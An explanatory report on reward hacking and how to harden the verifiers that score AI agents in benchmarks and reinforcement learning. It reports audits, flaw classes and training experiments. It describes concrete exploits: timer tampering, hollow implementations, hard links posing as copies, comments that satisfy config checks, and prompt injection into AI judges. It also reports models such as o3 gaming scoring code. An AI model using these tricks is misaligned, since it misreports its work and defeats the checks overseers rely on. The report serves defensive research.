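# Hardening the automated verifiers and reward checkers used in AI training and evaluation

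## What a task verifier is and what hardening means

A verifier is an automatic check that scores an AI agent's work. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, edit files and use other software tools. Developers train and test agents on far more tasks than people could grade by hand, so they use programs to grade the work. A test suite may run the agent's code, a timer may measure how fast it runs, or a second model may grade the answer. Developers then report the score as a benchmark result or use it as a reward in training.

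A verifier usually checks something narrower than its author intended. An agent that discovers the difference can earn full marks for work it has not done. Hardening means changing the verifier, or the environment it runs in, so that these shortcuts fail while honest solutions still pass.

### One task, from instruction to reward

A task environment is the package that holds a task. It contains an instruction in ordinary language, a workspace where the agent acts, and the verifier. The workspace is usually a container, which behaves like a small separate computer. Most environments also include a reference solution, a known correct answer that shows the task can be solved. Researchers also call it the gold solution, the gold patch or the oracle.

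In an invented example, a workspace holds a year of sales records and a short program that should add them up by month but counts refunds as sales. The instruction is to fix the program so that it writes the correct net total for each month to totals.csv. The agent opens the program, finds the line that drops the minus sign, corrects it, checks that the new totals look sensible, and stops. The verifier's script then runs the repaired program, opens totals.csv, and compares the twelve totals with those the task's author worked out beforehand. It records a reward of 1 if all of them match and 0 otherwise.

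Real environments have much the same structure. Harbor is a framework for running agent tasks, and its *Overview* describes a task as a directory containing an instruction file, an environment specification, a solution script and a test script. The test script must write a number to an agreed log file. In Harbor, one attempt by an agent is called a trial. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the same four components in Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of 89 hand-written command-line tasks. In Harbor's basic flow, the test script runs in the environment where the agent has just been working, with whatever the agent left behind, including any changes to the files and programs the script depends on.

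### Kinds of verifier

In mathematics, the usual verifier is an answer checker, which extracts the final answer from a response, standardises the notation and compares the result with an answer key. In programming, the standard verifier is a test suite, which runs the code and compares its behaviour with the expected behaviour, but only in the cases the test writers thought of.

A timing harness measures how fast a program runs as well as whether it is correct. In the KernelBench benchmark, agents write kernels, small programs for graphics processors, that should be correct and fast. The verifier compares the kernel's output with that of a reference implementation, then divides the reference's running time by the kernel's. The reward depends on this ratio, so an error in measuring either time distorts the reward.

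System administration tasks often produce no output to test, so the verifier inspects the machine's final state instead, such as whether a package is installed or whether a display reports the requested screen sizes. This kind of check does not cover how the agent reached that state. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives a Terminal-Bench task that requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, a file erased that way leaves the same traces as a file simply deleted, so no check on the final state can distinguish them.

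Proof checkers look like the safest kind of verifier. Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a machine can check, has a small core program that certifies each proof. But as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, the core certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem.

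Developers use models to grade work that no fixed rule can judge, such as essays or medical advice. An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade a response against a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A learned reward model is a network trained on examples of good and bad responses to output a score directly. A variant, the process reward model, scores each step of the reasoning. In both approaches, the grader's input includes the text being graded, which the agent wrote.

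### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned more. For chatbots, the reward long came from a learned model of human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, kept that set-up but replaced the preference model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. It named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the de facto new major stage of training.

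A common algorithm for it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt *i* earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Say that two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If one of those two passes came from a program that only looked right, it gets the same +1.73. Nothing in the formula separates a sound pass from an unsound one, which is why Gupta and Joshi remark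 that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

Benchmarks often use the same verifiers as RLVR because both need a task, a place to attempt it and a score, though RLVR needs them many times over. Harbor is presented as a framework for both evaluation and post-training. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes a training library that starts the task's sandbox, lets the model work, runs the task's own verifier once at the end and uses the resulting number as the reward. A flaw in that verifier can therefore inflate a published score and also reinforce bad behavior in the next model.

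### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier can pass wrong work or fail correct work. In the sales example the possibilities are these:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Work fulfils the instruction** | Correct acceptance: the program handles refunds and the totals match | False rejection: the totals are right, but the program writes 1200.0 where the test expects 1200.00 |
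| **Work does not fulfil the instruction** | False acceptance: the program prints the twelve expected numbers without reading the sales records | Correct rejection: the program still counts refunds as sales |

Researchers usually call a false acceptance a "false positive" and a false rejection a "false negative". Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use these terms in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The false acceptance rate is the probability that the verifier accepts, given that the work is wrong, and the false rejection rate is the probability that it rejects, given that the work is right.

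When a task is hard, many of a verifier's passes can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose a verifier rejects 5% of correct attempts and accepts 5% of wrong ones, and the agent solves the task in one attempt out of ten. Of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 95 of the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so about a third of all passes are false.

Whether a verdict is wrong also depends on what the designer wanted from the task. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting a correct answer reached by faulty steps is an error if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not if the designer wanted only the answer. They also separate random errors, which occur regardless of what the response looks like, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a particular word. An agent can learn to cause systematic errors but not random ones.

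### Reward hacking, and the two aims of hardening

Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing the task as intended. An exploit is one concrete way of doing this, and a task is hackable if its verifier accepts at least one exploit. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation distinguish two routes. In "solution contamination", the agent obtains information that reveals the answer, such as an online walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the scoring. Both count as reward hacking in this report, but they need repairs in different places, because better tests don't stop an agent from finding an answer left in its workspace.

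That is one reason the meaning of hardening has widened. Zhong and colleagues defined it as patching a verifier to eliminate exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) represents the environment as (*I*, *R*, *V*, *O*), where *I* is the instruction, *R* is the runtime in which the agent works, *V* is the verifier, and *O* is the output specification, which lists the files that may pass from the agent's workspace to a separate place for grading. Hardening may change *R*, *V* and *O*, but it must leave *I* unchanged and preserve the legitimate ways of carrying it out.

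KernelBench's verifier read the time from an ordinary Python function running in the same process as the code under test. The design relied on that code leaving the timer alone, but nothing enforced this, so a submission could tamper with the timer and report an enormous speedup for an unoptimised kernel. To repair this, Zhong and colleagues suggest checking the timer's integrity or moving the timing into a process that the agent cannot modify.

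Hardening has to lower false acceptances without raising false rejections, and these goals conflict because an exploit and an honest solution often share features. A verifier that rejects everything has no exploits, but it is useless. In the sales example, a maintainer might stop the program that prints memorised numbers by requiring the original adding-up function to remain. That would also reject every agent that sensibly rewrote the function. Running the program on a second set of records, which the agent has never seen, blocks the same exploit while rejecting few honest solutions.

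Sometimes it is harder to tell which repair is better. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Terminal-Bench tasks, which asked the agent to debug a logistic regression (a simple statistical model), an automated repair added a comparison of the program's gradients with those of a reference. This stopped agents from faking the signal that the model had converged, but it also failed honest agents that had added regularisation, a standard technique that changes the gradients. Although isolating code in separate processes is a sound principle, it broke some KernelBench submissions that used the graphics libraries in an unusual but permissible way.

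### Cheating by developers

A developer who submits an agent to a leaderboard has much more access than the agent gets in a normal run. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* uses the word "cheating" only for cases where the submitter alters the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives it information about particular tasks. The benchmark's maintainers removed one agent, OB-1, because its program file contained encrypted solutions, and the company behind it apologised publicly. Another company had uploaded each task's tests along with its agent, which it said was an accident. The maintainers removed that entry and invited the company to resubmit.

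Zhong and colleagues argue that no patch to a verifier can stop cheating by a developer who controls the software around the agent. Such a developer can get past any defence written in code, for example by secretly giving the agent the correct answers. The remedies are rules and disclosure. Terminal-Bench now requires a record of the agent's actions for every passing trial and takes down submissions that cheat. Reward hacking by the model carries a milder penalty, a reward of zero for the trial.

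*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a line between reward hacking and cheating that auditors can apply. Its automated auditor must start the benchmark through the official entry point, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on what a model could observe and do during the evaluation. The paper classes anything beyond that as cheating. Some cases are still hard to classify. ForgeCode's agent began its trials by building a file of notes, and in several trials it fetched the solution from the internet into that file. Terminal-Bench listed this as cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking.

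### From specification gaming to planned attacks

Reinforcement learning had this problem, called specification gaming, long before language models did. The usual example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. An agent trained to maximize its score went in circles collecting points and did not finish the race. Ignorance could explain this, since the agent had no notion of what a race was.

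METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) made that explanation hard to defend for newer systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, reported that several of them had tampered with scoring code or looked up stored answers on its tasks. Most of its evidence concerned OpenAI's o3, which reward-hacked in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the gap might exist because the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the software around the model differed. Both rates are for a pre-release version of o3, and METR thought its searches had probably missed cases.

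After one such run, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. Adding an instruction not to cheat barely changed the behaviour on the task where METR tried it. Models receive no reward during an evaluation, so METR interprets the behaviour as a habit carried over from training, though the evidence for this is indirect. METR also warned against simply penalising the hacks that a monitor catches, because that could teach a model to hack more subtly. METR thought patching the exploit in the scoring function would be more robust, though harder.

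For a while, maintainers hardened verifiers one complaint at a time. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, for example, revised 28 of its 89 tasks after a review by users (*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, 2026). Programming contests had already gone further. On Codeforces, a competition site, participants can submit inputs that break other people's accepted solutions, and each successful input immediately joins the final test set (*Every Benchmark Is Broken*).

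In 2026 researchers began to automate that adversarial search for agent tasks. Wang and colleagues argued for scanning benchmarks before agents exploit them. Zhong and colleagues found that 16% of 1,968 terminal tasks were hackable. They then set one agent to attack verifiers and a second agent, running on the same model, to repair them. The Terminal-Bench repository has since adopted an early version of that loop to audit its tasks.

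## How verifiers fail, and how often

Most verifier failures have causes that a software security engineer would recognise. Wang and colleagues traced published cases of reward hacking on agent benchmarks to their root causes and sorted the causes into eight classes. They turned the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, a set of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers to answer before releasing a benchmark. Most of the questions target particular flaws, but the last few call for an adversarial review of the whole pipeline, in which the reviewer asks about each input the scorer reads, "what if the agent controlled this?"

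### The eight flaw classes

Poor isolation means the agent works in the same container as the verifier, or even in the same process. The designer assumes that nothing the agent leaves behind will affect the grading. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs from GitHub projects, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests in one container. Before running the tests, it restores a known list of test files but leaves any other files the agent added, and the testing framework loads some of these automatically. A submission can therefore change how the tests report their results. The fix is to grade in a separate container and copy over only the agent's work.

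A second common mistake is to leave the answers where a model can find them. NetArena, a benchmark of network-management tasks, published all 5,000 question-and-answer pairs for one of its applications in its public code repository. Removing answer files and restricting internet access fixes the simple cases, but not MLE-bench, which builds its tasks from Kaggle machine-learning competitions. MLE-bench created its hidden test labels by splitting public data with a fixed random seed, so anyone could repeat the split and recover the labels. Even with a secret seed, the labels leaked because the test rows kept identifiers that matched the public data. Tasks like these need test data that nobody can match to a public source.

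Some verifiers execute data that the agent controls because their designers assumed an answer would be only text. AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, graded its database questions with code that ran certain answers as Python, so one answer could alter the comparison routine for every later question. Moving the grader to another machine does not help, because it still runs the agent's text there. The grader should instead parse the answer as plain data and reject anything in the wrong format. If it must run the agent's code, it should do so in a restricted sandbox.

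Injection into AI judges is a similar problem in ordinary language. For some tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of website navigation, the grader pastes the agent's answer straight into an AI judge's prompt. An agent can word its answer as an instruction, which the judge may follow instead of grading the answer. The checklist recommends marking off the agent's text, removing anything that looks like an instruction, and checking the verdict against a fixed rule where one exists.

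Weak string matching marks an answer as correct if it contains the right words. Many WebArena tasks are scored this way, so a response that lists many possible values can pass. Short answers need an exact or nearly exact match. Designers should also check that the scorer rejects wrong answers.

Gaps in the evaluation logic let a task pass without a completed check, usually because the code treats the absence of a failure as success. In the version of Terminal-Bench that Wang and colleagues examined, the scoring code counted a task as solved if every test result was a pass, which is also true when there are no results. The fix is to fail tasks by default and require evidence that every test ran. An easy way to find such gaps, included in the checklist, is to run an agent that submits nothing and investigate any task where it scores above zero.

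Trust in untrusted output means the verifier reads its result from a place where the agent could have written it. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long programming tasks, read the final reward from a file in a directory that the agent could write to. The software reading that file could not determine whether the agent had written it. The grader should compute the result itself, somewhere the agent cannot reach.

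Finally, designers often give agents more permissions than the task requires, such as administrator rights or open internet access, and assume that agents won't use the extra ones. AgentBench's database container ran with administrator rights and could control other containers on the host machine, though its tasks needed neither. Designers should grant only the permissions each task needs.

The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues use the flaw in SWE-bench Verified as their example of poor isolation, but they list it under trust in untrusted output in their results table. Both labels fit, since the agent can tamper with the test run and the grader then accepts the report.

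### How small flaws combine

An unnecessary permission rarely breaks a benchmark without another flaw. In AgentBench, the flaw in the answer parser let an agent change scores inside one container. With administrator rights and control over the host's containers, the agent could use the same flaw to take control of the whole machine. MLE-bench's predictable split mattered because agents had internet access and could download the original data. In WebArena, the agent's browser could open files on the local disk, including task files that contained the answers.

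A reviewer who rates each flaw separately will underrate some of them. For example, a browser that can open local files looks harmless on its own, but it can expose the answers if they are stored on the same disk. Wang and colleagues rate excessive permissions by what they allow when combined with other flaws.

### Checks that look at the wrong thing

Many exploits work without modifying the grader. The test checks for something that normally accompanies a correct solution, and the agent produces it without solving the task. Zeng and colleagues give several examples from terminal tasks. One task required making a Linux service depend on a particular disk at startup. The test searched the configuration file for the right setting, so an agent added the setting as a comment, which the system ignores. Another task required a script to diagnose failing disks, and the agent wrote one that looked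 at names such as "healthy_ssd" and ignored the diagnostic data.

Checks on the final state can fail in the same way. One task required a script that clones a disk image, but an agent's script created a hard link, a second name for the same file. The verifier confirmed that the "copy" existed and matched the original byte for byte, which is true of any hard link. Changing the original and checking that the copy stayed the same would have exposed the link. Likewise, giving the disks neutral names would have exposed the fake diagnosis.

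In *Good Benchmarks*, a guide based on experience with Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) argues that tests should verify outcomes and that comparing source code as text is brittle. Bercovich attributes many bad tests to authors who build the verifier backwards from their own solution. Under the guide's rough standard, a task is well specified if two experts could each write a verifier from the instruction alone and any solution that passed one would pass the other.

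That standard is harder to apply when the instruction names a method. Zeng and colleagues also describe an agent that was told to identify network addresses by capturing traffic. It read them from the application's source code instead, and the verifier checked only the addresses in its report. This is a hack if the point was to capture traffic, but a sensible engineer might take the same shortcut if the point was just to find the addresses. Bercovich would generally let the agent choose its method and restrict that choice only to prevent cheating.

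### Correct work with unrequested changes

A verifier can also pass an agent that did the job and then did something extra. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, looked for this problem in two benchmarks where agents act on people's behalf. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as those for payments and music. In WorkArena, agents use a browser to fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, a business software platform. A correct run has to make the requested change (the postcondition) and leave everything else alone (the frame condition).

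The method comes from mutation testing, in which engineers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. Abrich took each benchmark's reference solution, made one edit by hand, and replayed the edited solution through the benchmark's normal actions. Some edits left out work or entered a wrong value, while others added an unrequested change. A separate check inspected the stored data before the benchmark's own verifier scored the result. A pass counted as a false acceptance only if the separate check confirmed the error.

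In AppWorld, the extra change was a repeat of the last action that wrote data. Abrich tried this on 48 tasks (three variants of each of 16 templates), and 39 runs passed. In 33 of those, the repeat added no counted change to the data, so it may have been harmless. The other six were confirmed false acceptances from two templates. In one, the agent asked a coworker twice for the same share of a dinner bill. The tests matched each request to somebody who owed money but did not count the requests. In the other, the agent added the same song to a queue twice.

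WorkArena's form verifier was designed to detect unrequested changes. A script in the web page set a flag when the agent altered a field outside the task, but submitting the form loaded a new page, which usually erased the flag. When the verifier ran once after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. Abrich planned 84 such comparisons, but the other 48 were unusable, mostly because serial numbers changed or fields could not be edited.

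With a check after every entry, detection depended on when the browser reported the extra entry. The verifier caught all 12 runs that filled the extra field first and the four that filled an extra drop-down menu last, but it passed all eight that ended with an extra text or reference field. Browsers report a change to a menu immediately, but they report a change to a text field only when the user leaves the field. Here the user left it by pressing "submit", so the browser didn't report the change until then.

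Both verifiers did much better on missing or incorrect work, rejecting 252 of 261 such runs. The other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value. The contrast is partly due to the study's design, because Abrich had read the verifiers' code before writing the edits and knew where they might be weak. The study therefore shows that these loopholes exist, but not how common they are. Abrich also runs a company that makes tools for checking automated actions.

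The repairs were small. Adding one count for each affected AppWorld template let the verifier reject all six duplicates and accept all six matching correct runs. Storing WorkArena's flag outside the page let the verifier reject all 12 edited runs and accept all 12 correct ones. Isolating the grader would not have helped here, because the agent never interfered with it.

These loopholes can also affect training. Three published training methods use a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that includes the three payment tasks, and their reward formulas would give the duplicate payment request full marks. Abrich did not train a model to test whether it would learn to send duplicate requests. In older AppWorld runs on different tasks, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request sent the same request twice, but all 29 failed anyway.

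### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues checked how widespread the eight classes are by running their automated auditor, BenchJack, on ten popular benchmarks. BenchJack directs an ordinary coding agent, which reads a benchmark's source code and maps the points where the output of the agent being tested enters the grading. The coding agent then looks for each class of flaw, with help from standard code scanners, and builds and runs an exploit. The table shows how many tasks the exploits passed without solving them.

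| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks passed by exploit | Main flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 500 of 500 | Untrusted output |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing software bugs | 731 of 731 | Isolation, untrusted output |
| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | 17 of 17 | Isolation, untrusted output |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 241 of 241 | Isolation |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 of 369 | Untrusted output |
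| WebArena | Website navigation | 812 of 812 | Answers within reach, string matching |
| NetArena | Network management | 5,000 of 5,030 | Execution of agent's data |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 74 of 75 | Answers within reach, logic gaps |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 79 of 88 | Isolation |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 300 of 903 | Execution of agent's data |

The exploit scored low on AgentBench because it applied only to the database portion, where it passed every task, so the result is not evidence of a strong defence. SkillsBench's nine misses came from container errors. The Terminal-Bench figure is for 241 tasks, although the paper elsewhere lists 89 for that benchmark.

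The perfect score on WebArena is probably too high. BenchJack used a stand-in for the language model, and on tasks with an AI judge, the stand-in also answered the judge's calls. A real agent could not normally do that, and it seems to conflict with the paper's rule that exploits may use only what a model can do during an evaluation. Only some tasks use the judge, so WebArena would still be very vulnerable without this exploit.

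BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws. This count is less certain than the scores, because the tool ran its exploits but logged individual flaws as detected and not yet verified. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were relatively few, but they tended to expose every task. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how exposed a benchmark is, because a designer could fix dozens of bugs in individual tasks and barely change the share of tasks that an agent can hack.

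BenchJack could read the source code, so its results show what a well-informed attacker could do, not how often an agent would find these exploits in a normal run.

### Audits of terminal tasks

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), from Fewshot Corp and Carnegie Mellon University, tested a weaker attacker, one that could not see the verifier's code. The researchers started with 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks. Most came from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, and the rest from Terminal-Bench and related benchmarks. They told three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to look for ways of passing without doing the work. More than 40,000 trials produced 395 candidate tasks. A more intensive second round, with an AI judge and some manual checks, confirmed 331 as hackable.

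The resulting dataset, Terminal Wrench, contains the hackable tasks, with records of 3,632 successful hacks and 2,352 honest runs. Two later papers with many of the same authors describe an audit with the same 3,632 hacks, but the three papers report different numbers of hackable tasks.

| Paper (2026) | Tasks examined | Hackable tasks | From SETA | From the Terminal-Bench family | In Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
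|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

The totals for tasks examined differ because 108 tasks appear in two of the five benchmarks. Counting those tasks once reduces the total from 1,968 to 1,860. The increase in hackable tasks between June and October is harder to explain. All of it comes from the Terminal-Bench family, where the number of hackable tasks doubled. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the share of hackable tasks rose from 15% to 53%.

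Zeng and colleagues do not explain this in their main text or audit appendix. Double counting would not be enough, since the April figures for the Terminal-Bench family total only 107 even with the overlaps left in. Applying a looser standard to the April candidates would not be enough either, since there were only 395 in total. The authors may have reclassified some runs or added others, but then the number of hacks should probably have changed too. Until they explain it, the 53% figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0 is hard to rely on. The lower figures are easier to rely on because the April and June papers nearly agree on them.

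Even the lower figures leave out some hackable tasks, because an audit can only count the exploits that its attackers find. The choice of attacker made a large difference. In the second round, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 runs despite the instruction to cheat, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38. Because the researchers told the models to cheat, the figures don't estimate how often agents cheat unprompted. The AI judge seems to have identified hacks fairly reliably. Zhong and colleagues manually reviewed the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no mistakes.

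The blind attackers also found different weaknesses than BenchJack did. In 2,243 of the 3,632 hacks, the agent submitted what Bercovich and colleagues call a hollow implementation, which passes the tests but contains no real logic. Only 428 involved replacing or altering system programs or standard software libraries. The categories overlap, but better isolation would apparently leave many of these exploits working, because the tests checked too little.

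Bercovich and colleagues also used the dataset to test whether a monitor could detect the hacks afterwards. GPT-5.4 read each record and rated how suspicious it looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of the hacks. When the researchers removed the agents' commentary and left only their actions and the results, it caught 44%. Monitoring after the fact is therefore a weak substitute for a sound verifier, particularly if the agent does not state its plans.

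### Why exploits recur, and why one task has several

BenchJack's exploit passed every Terminal-Bench task, while the blind attackers found hacks for about 15% of the tasks in version 2.0 in the first two counts. Much of that gap probably arises because BenchJack attacked the machinery the tasks share, whereas Bercovich and colleagues describe their exploits as specific to individual tasks.

Tasks in a benchmark usually share a harness, the software that starts each task, runs the tests and records the score, so a flaw in the harness affects all of them. Every KernelBench task, for example, used the same vulnerable timer. Benchmarks that run on the same harness can also share its weaknesses. FrontierSWE and SkillsBench both run on Harbor, and in both, the agent shared a container with the verifier and could write to the location from which Harbor read the reward.

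Similar exploits recur even in tasks that share little code. Zhong and colleagues found that agents in several benchmarks read answers from unprotected files and replaced system programs with imitations. These exploits can still be task-specific, because the same idea takes a different form in each task. An imitation program, for example, has to produce the output that the task's test expects. Repairing shared code can protect every task that uses it, but a repair to one task's test usually has to be adapted for the next.

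A single task often has several exploits because its verifier relies on several pieces of evidence, and an agent may be able to fake any of them. One SETA task asked for a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Instead of setting it up, agents installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replaced the program that reports screen sizes. Checking that the reporting program is genuine would stop only the last of these.

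For the same reason, a verifier that blocks every known exploit may still be easy to hack. Wang and colleagues had an agent patch the ten benchmarks once. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working, but on six of the benchmarks, new attacks kept the share of hackable tasks to at least half of what it had been.

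## What a faulty verifier teaches a model in training

The harm a faulty verifier does in training depends on how often it is wrong, and even more on whether the model can learn to cause its errors.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier passes correct work with probability *t* and wrong work with probability *f*, and the model produces correct work with probability *p*. The expected reward for one attempt is

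*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*.

With *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20, the average reward is 0.20 + 0.75*p*. A model that never solves the task earns 0.20 on average, and one that always solves it earns 0.95. Each real improvement here adds three quarters of what it would add under a perfect verifier. Any real improvement raises the average reward as long as *t* is greater than *f*.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves a correct attempt with (*t* − *f*)(1 − *p*) on average and a wrong one with −(*t* − *f*)*p*. The subtraction cancels the free reward *f*. As Gupta and Joshi note, the remaining signal is proportional to *t* − *f*.

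If the model solves the task in one attempt out of ten, the verifier passes 27.5% of attempts. In a large group, correct attempts get an average advantage of +1.51 and wrong ones get −0.17. A perfect verifier would give +3.00 and −0.33. The faulty verifier halves the difference in average advantage between correct and wrong attempts, so training moves in the right direction at about half the speed.

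Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this reasoning into a model of a whole training run. In its simplest form, and in the notation used here,

rate of change of *p* = *η* × (*t* − *f*)/*σ* × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only *t* − *f* can be negative, so its sign decides whether the model gets better or worse. The equation also implies that a model that never solves a task can't start learning it, because there is no correct attempt to reinforce.

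To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 training steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first try.

| Correct work passes (*t*) | Wrong work passes (*f*) | *t* − *f* | Problems solved after training |
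|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the equation predicted. In the second row, which is close to the worked example, the model made almost three quarters of the gain it made with perfect verdicts. Rad and colleagues also predict that random errors slow training without changing its end point. The experiment is consistent with that but can't confirm it, because training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind.

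The two rows with a difference of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections. One reason is that the equation divides by *σ*. Most attempts at hard tasks are wrong, so wrongly accepting many of them makes the rewards vary more, which increases *σ* and weakens the signal.

### Errors a model can learn to cause

A wrong program that passes a test suite once will normally pass it every time. An *f* of 0.20 might therefore mean that a fifth of the model's wrong attempts always pass and the rest always fail. The calculation so far instead treats *f* as a fixed property of the verifier, with every wrong attempt passing at random with that probability.

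The worked example then has three kinds of attempt:

| Attempt | Share of attempts | Chance of passing | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 0.95 | +1.51 |
| Wrong, but the tests miss the error | 18% | 1.00 | +1.62 |
| Wrong, and the tests catch it | 72% | 0.00 | −0.62 |

The error rates start the same as before, but training now reinforces undetected wrong programs slightly more than correct ones. Training also makes detected wrong programs rarer, so undetected ones become a growing share of all wrong programs, and *f* rises from 0.20 towards 1. Once *f* passes 0.95, *t* − *f* is negative and further training makes correct programs less common.

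Removing the false rejections would not solve this, because correct programs and undetected wrong ones would then earn the same reward. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of answer earn equal reward, the kind that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. They derived this for different correct answers, but it should also apply to a wrong answer that always passes. An easy wrong program is likely to be more common at the start than a difficult correct one. Abrich makes the related point that training would neither correct nor encourage the duplicate payment requests in AppWorld, because runs that contain them earn the same reward as correct runs.

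*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when reward rises while correctness falls. Let *a* be the share of attempts the verifier accepts and *h* the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. Assuming no false rejections, the share of correct attempts is *a*(1 − *h*). If *a* rises from 50% to 60% while *h* rises from 20% to 40%, reward rises but the share of correct attempts falls from 40% to 36%.

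In their analysis, two things drive the growth of *h*. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted work, so a larger share pushes the model harder towards making more of them. Second, the features that separate correct answers from rejected ones may be even more typical of the accepted errors, in which case learning those features favours the errors too. This overlap can also have the opposite effect, and if it is strong enough, *h* shrinks.

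Moya and colleagues also proved that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone. Their proof compares two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The model receives the same rewards in both, so the prompts, responses, verdicts and updates are also the same, and no method that uses only this record can tell the worlds apart. The proof assumes no outside knowledge of which answers are correct, so an engineer may still be able to catch errors by reading a sample of the accepted programs.

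### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can learn to trigger a verifier's errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. An exact checker is easy to write for this task, so they could build faults into a copy of it and compare the reward the model received with the reward the exact checker would have given. They set the difficulty so that training with the exact checker took the models from about 20% correct to about 90%.

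Random errors delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues had predicted. Consistent false rejections also delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

Consistent false acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off too low.

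In other runs, the checker passed any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and mostly reasoned as usual, so accuracy again levelled off. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation Python code and made up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from the exact checker. It is positive if those responses tend to be better than the rest. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while common triggers with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to die out before they did any harm.

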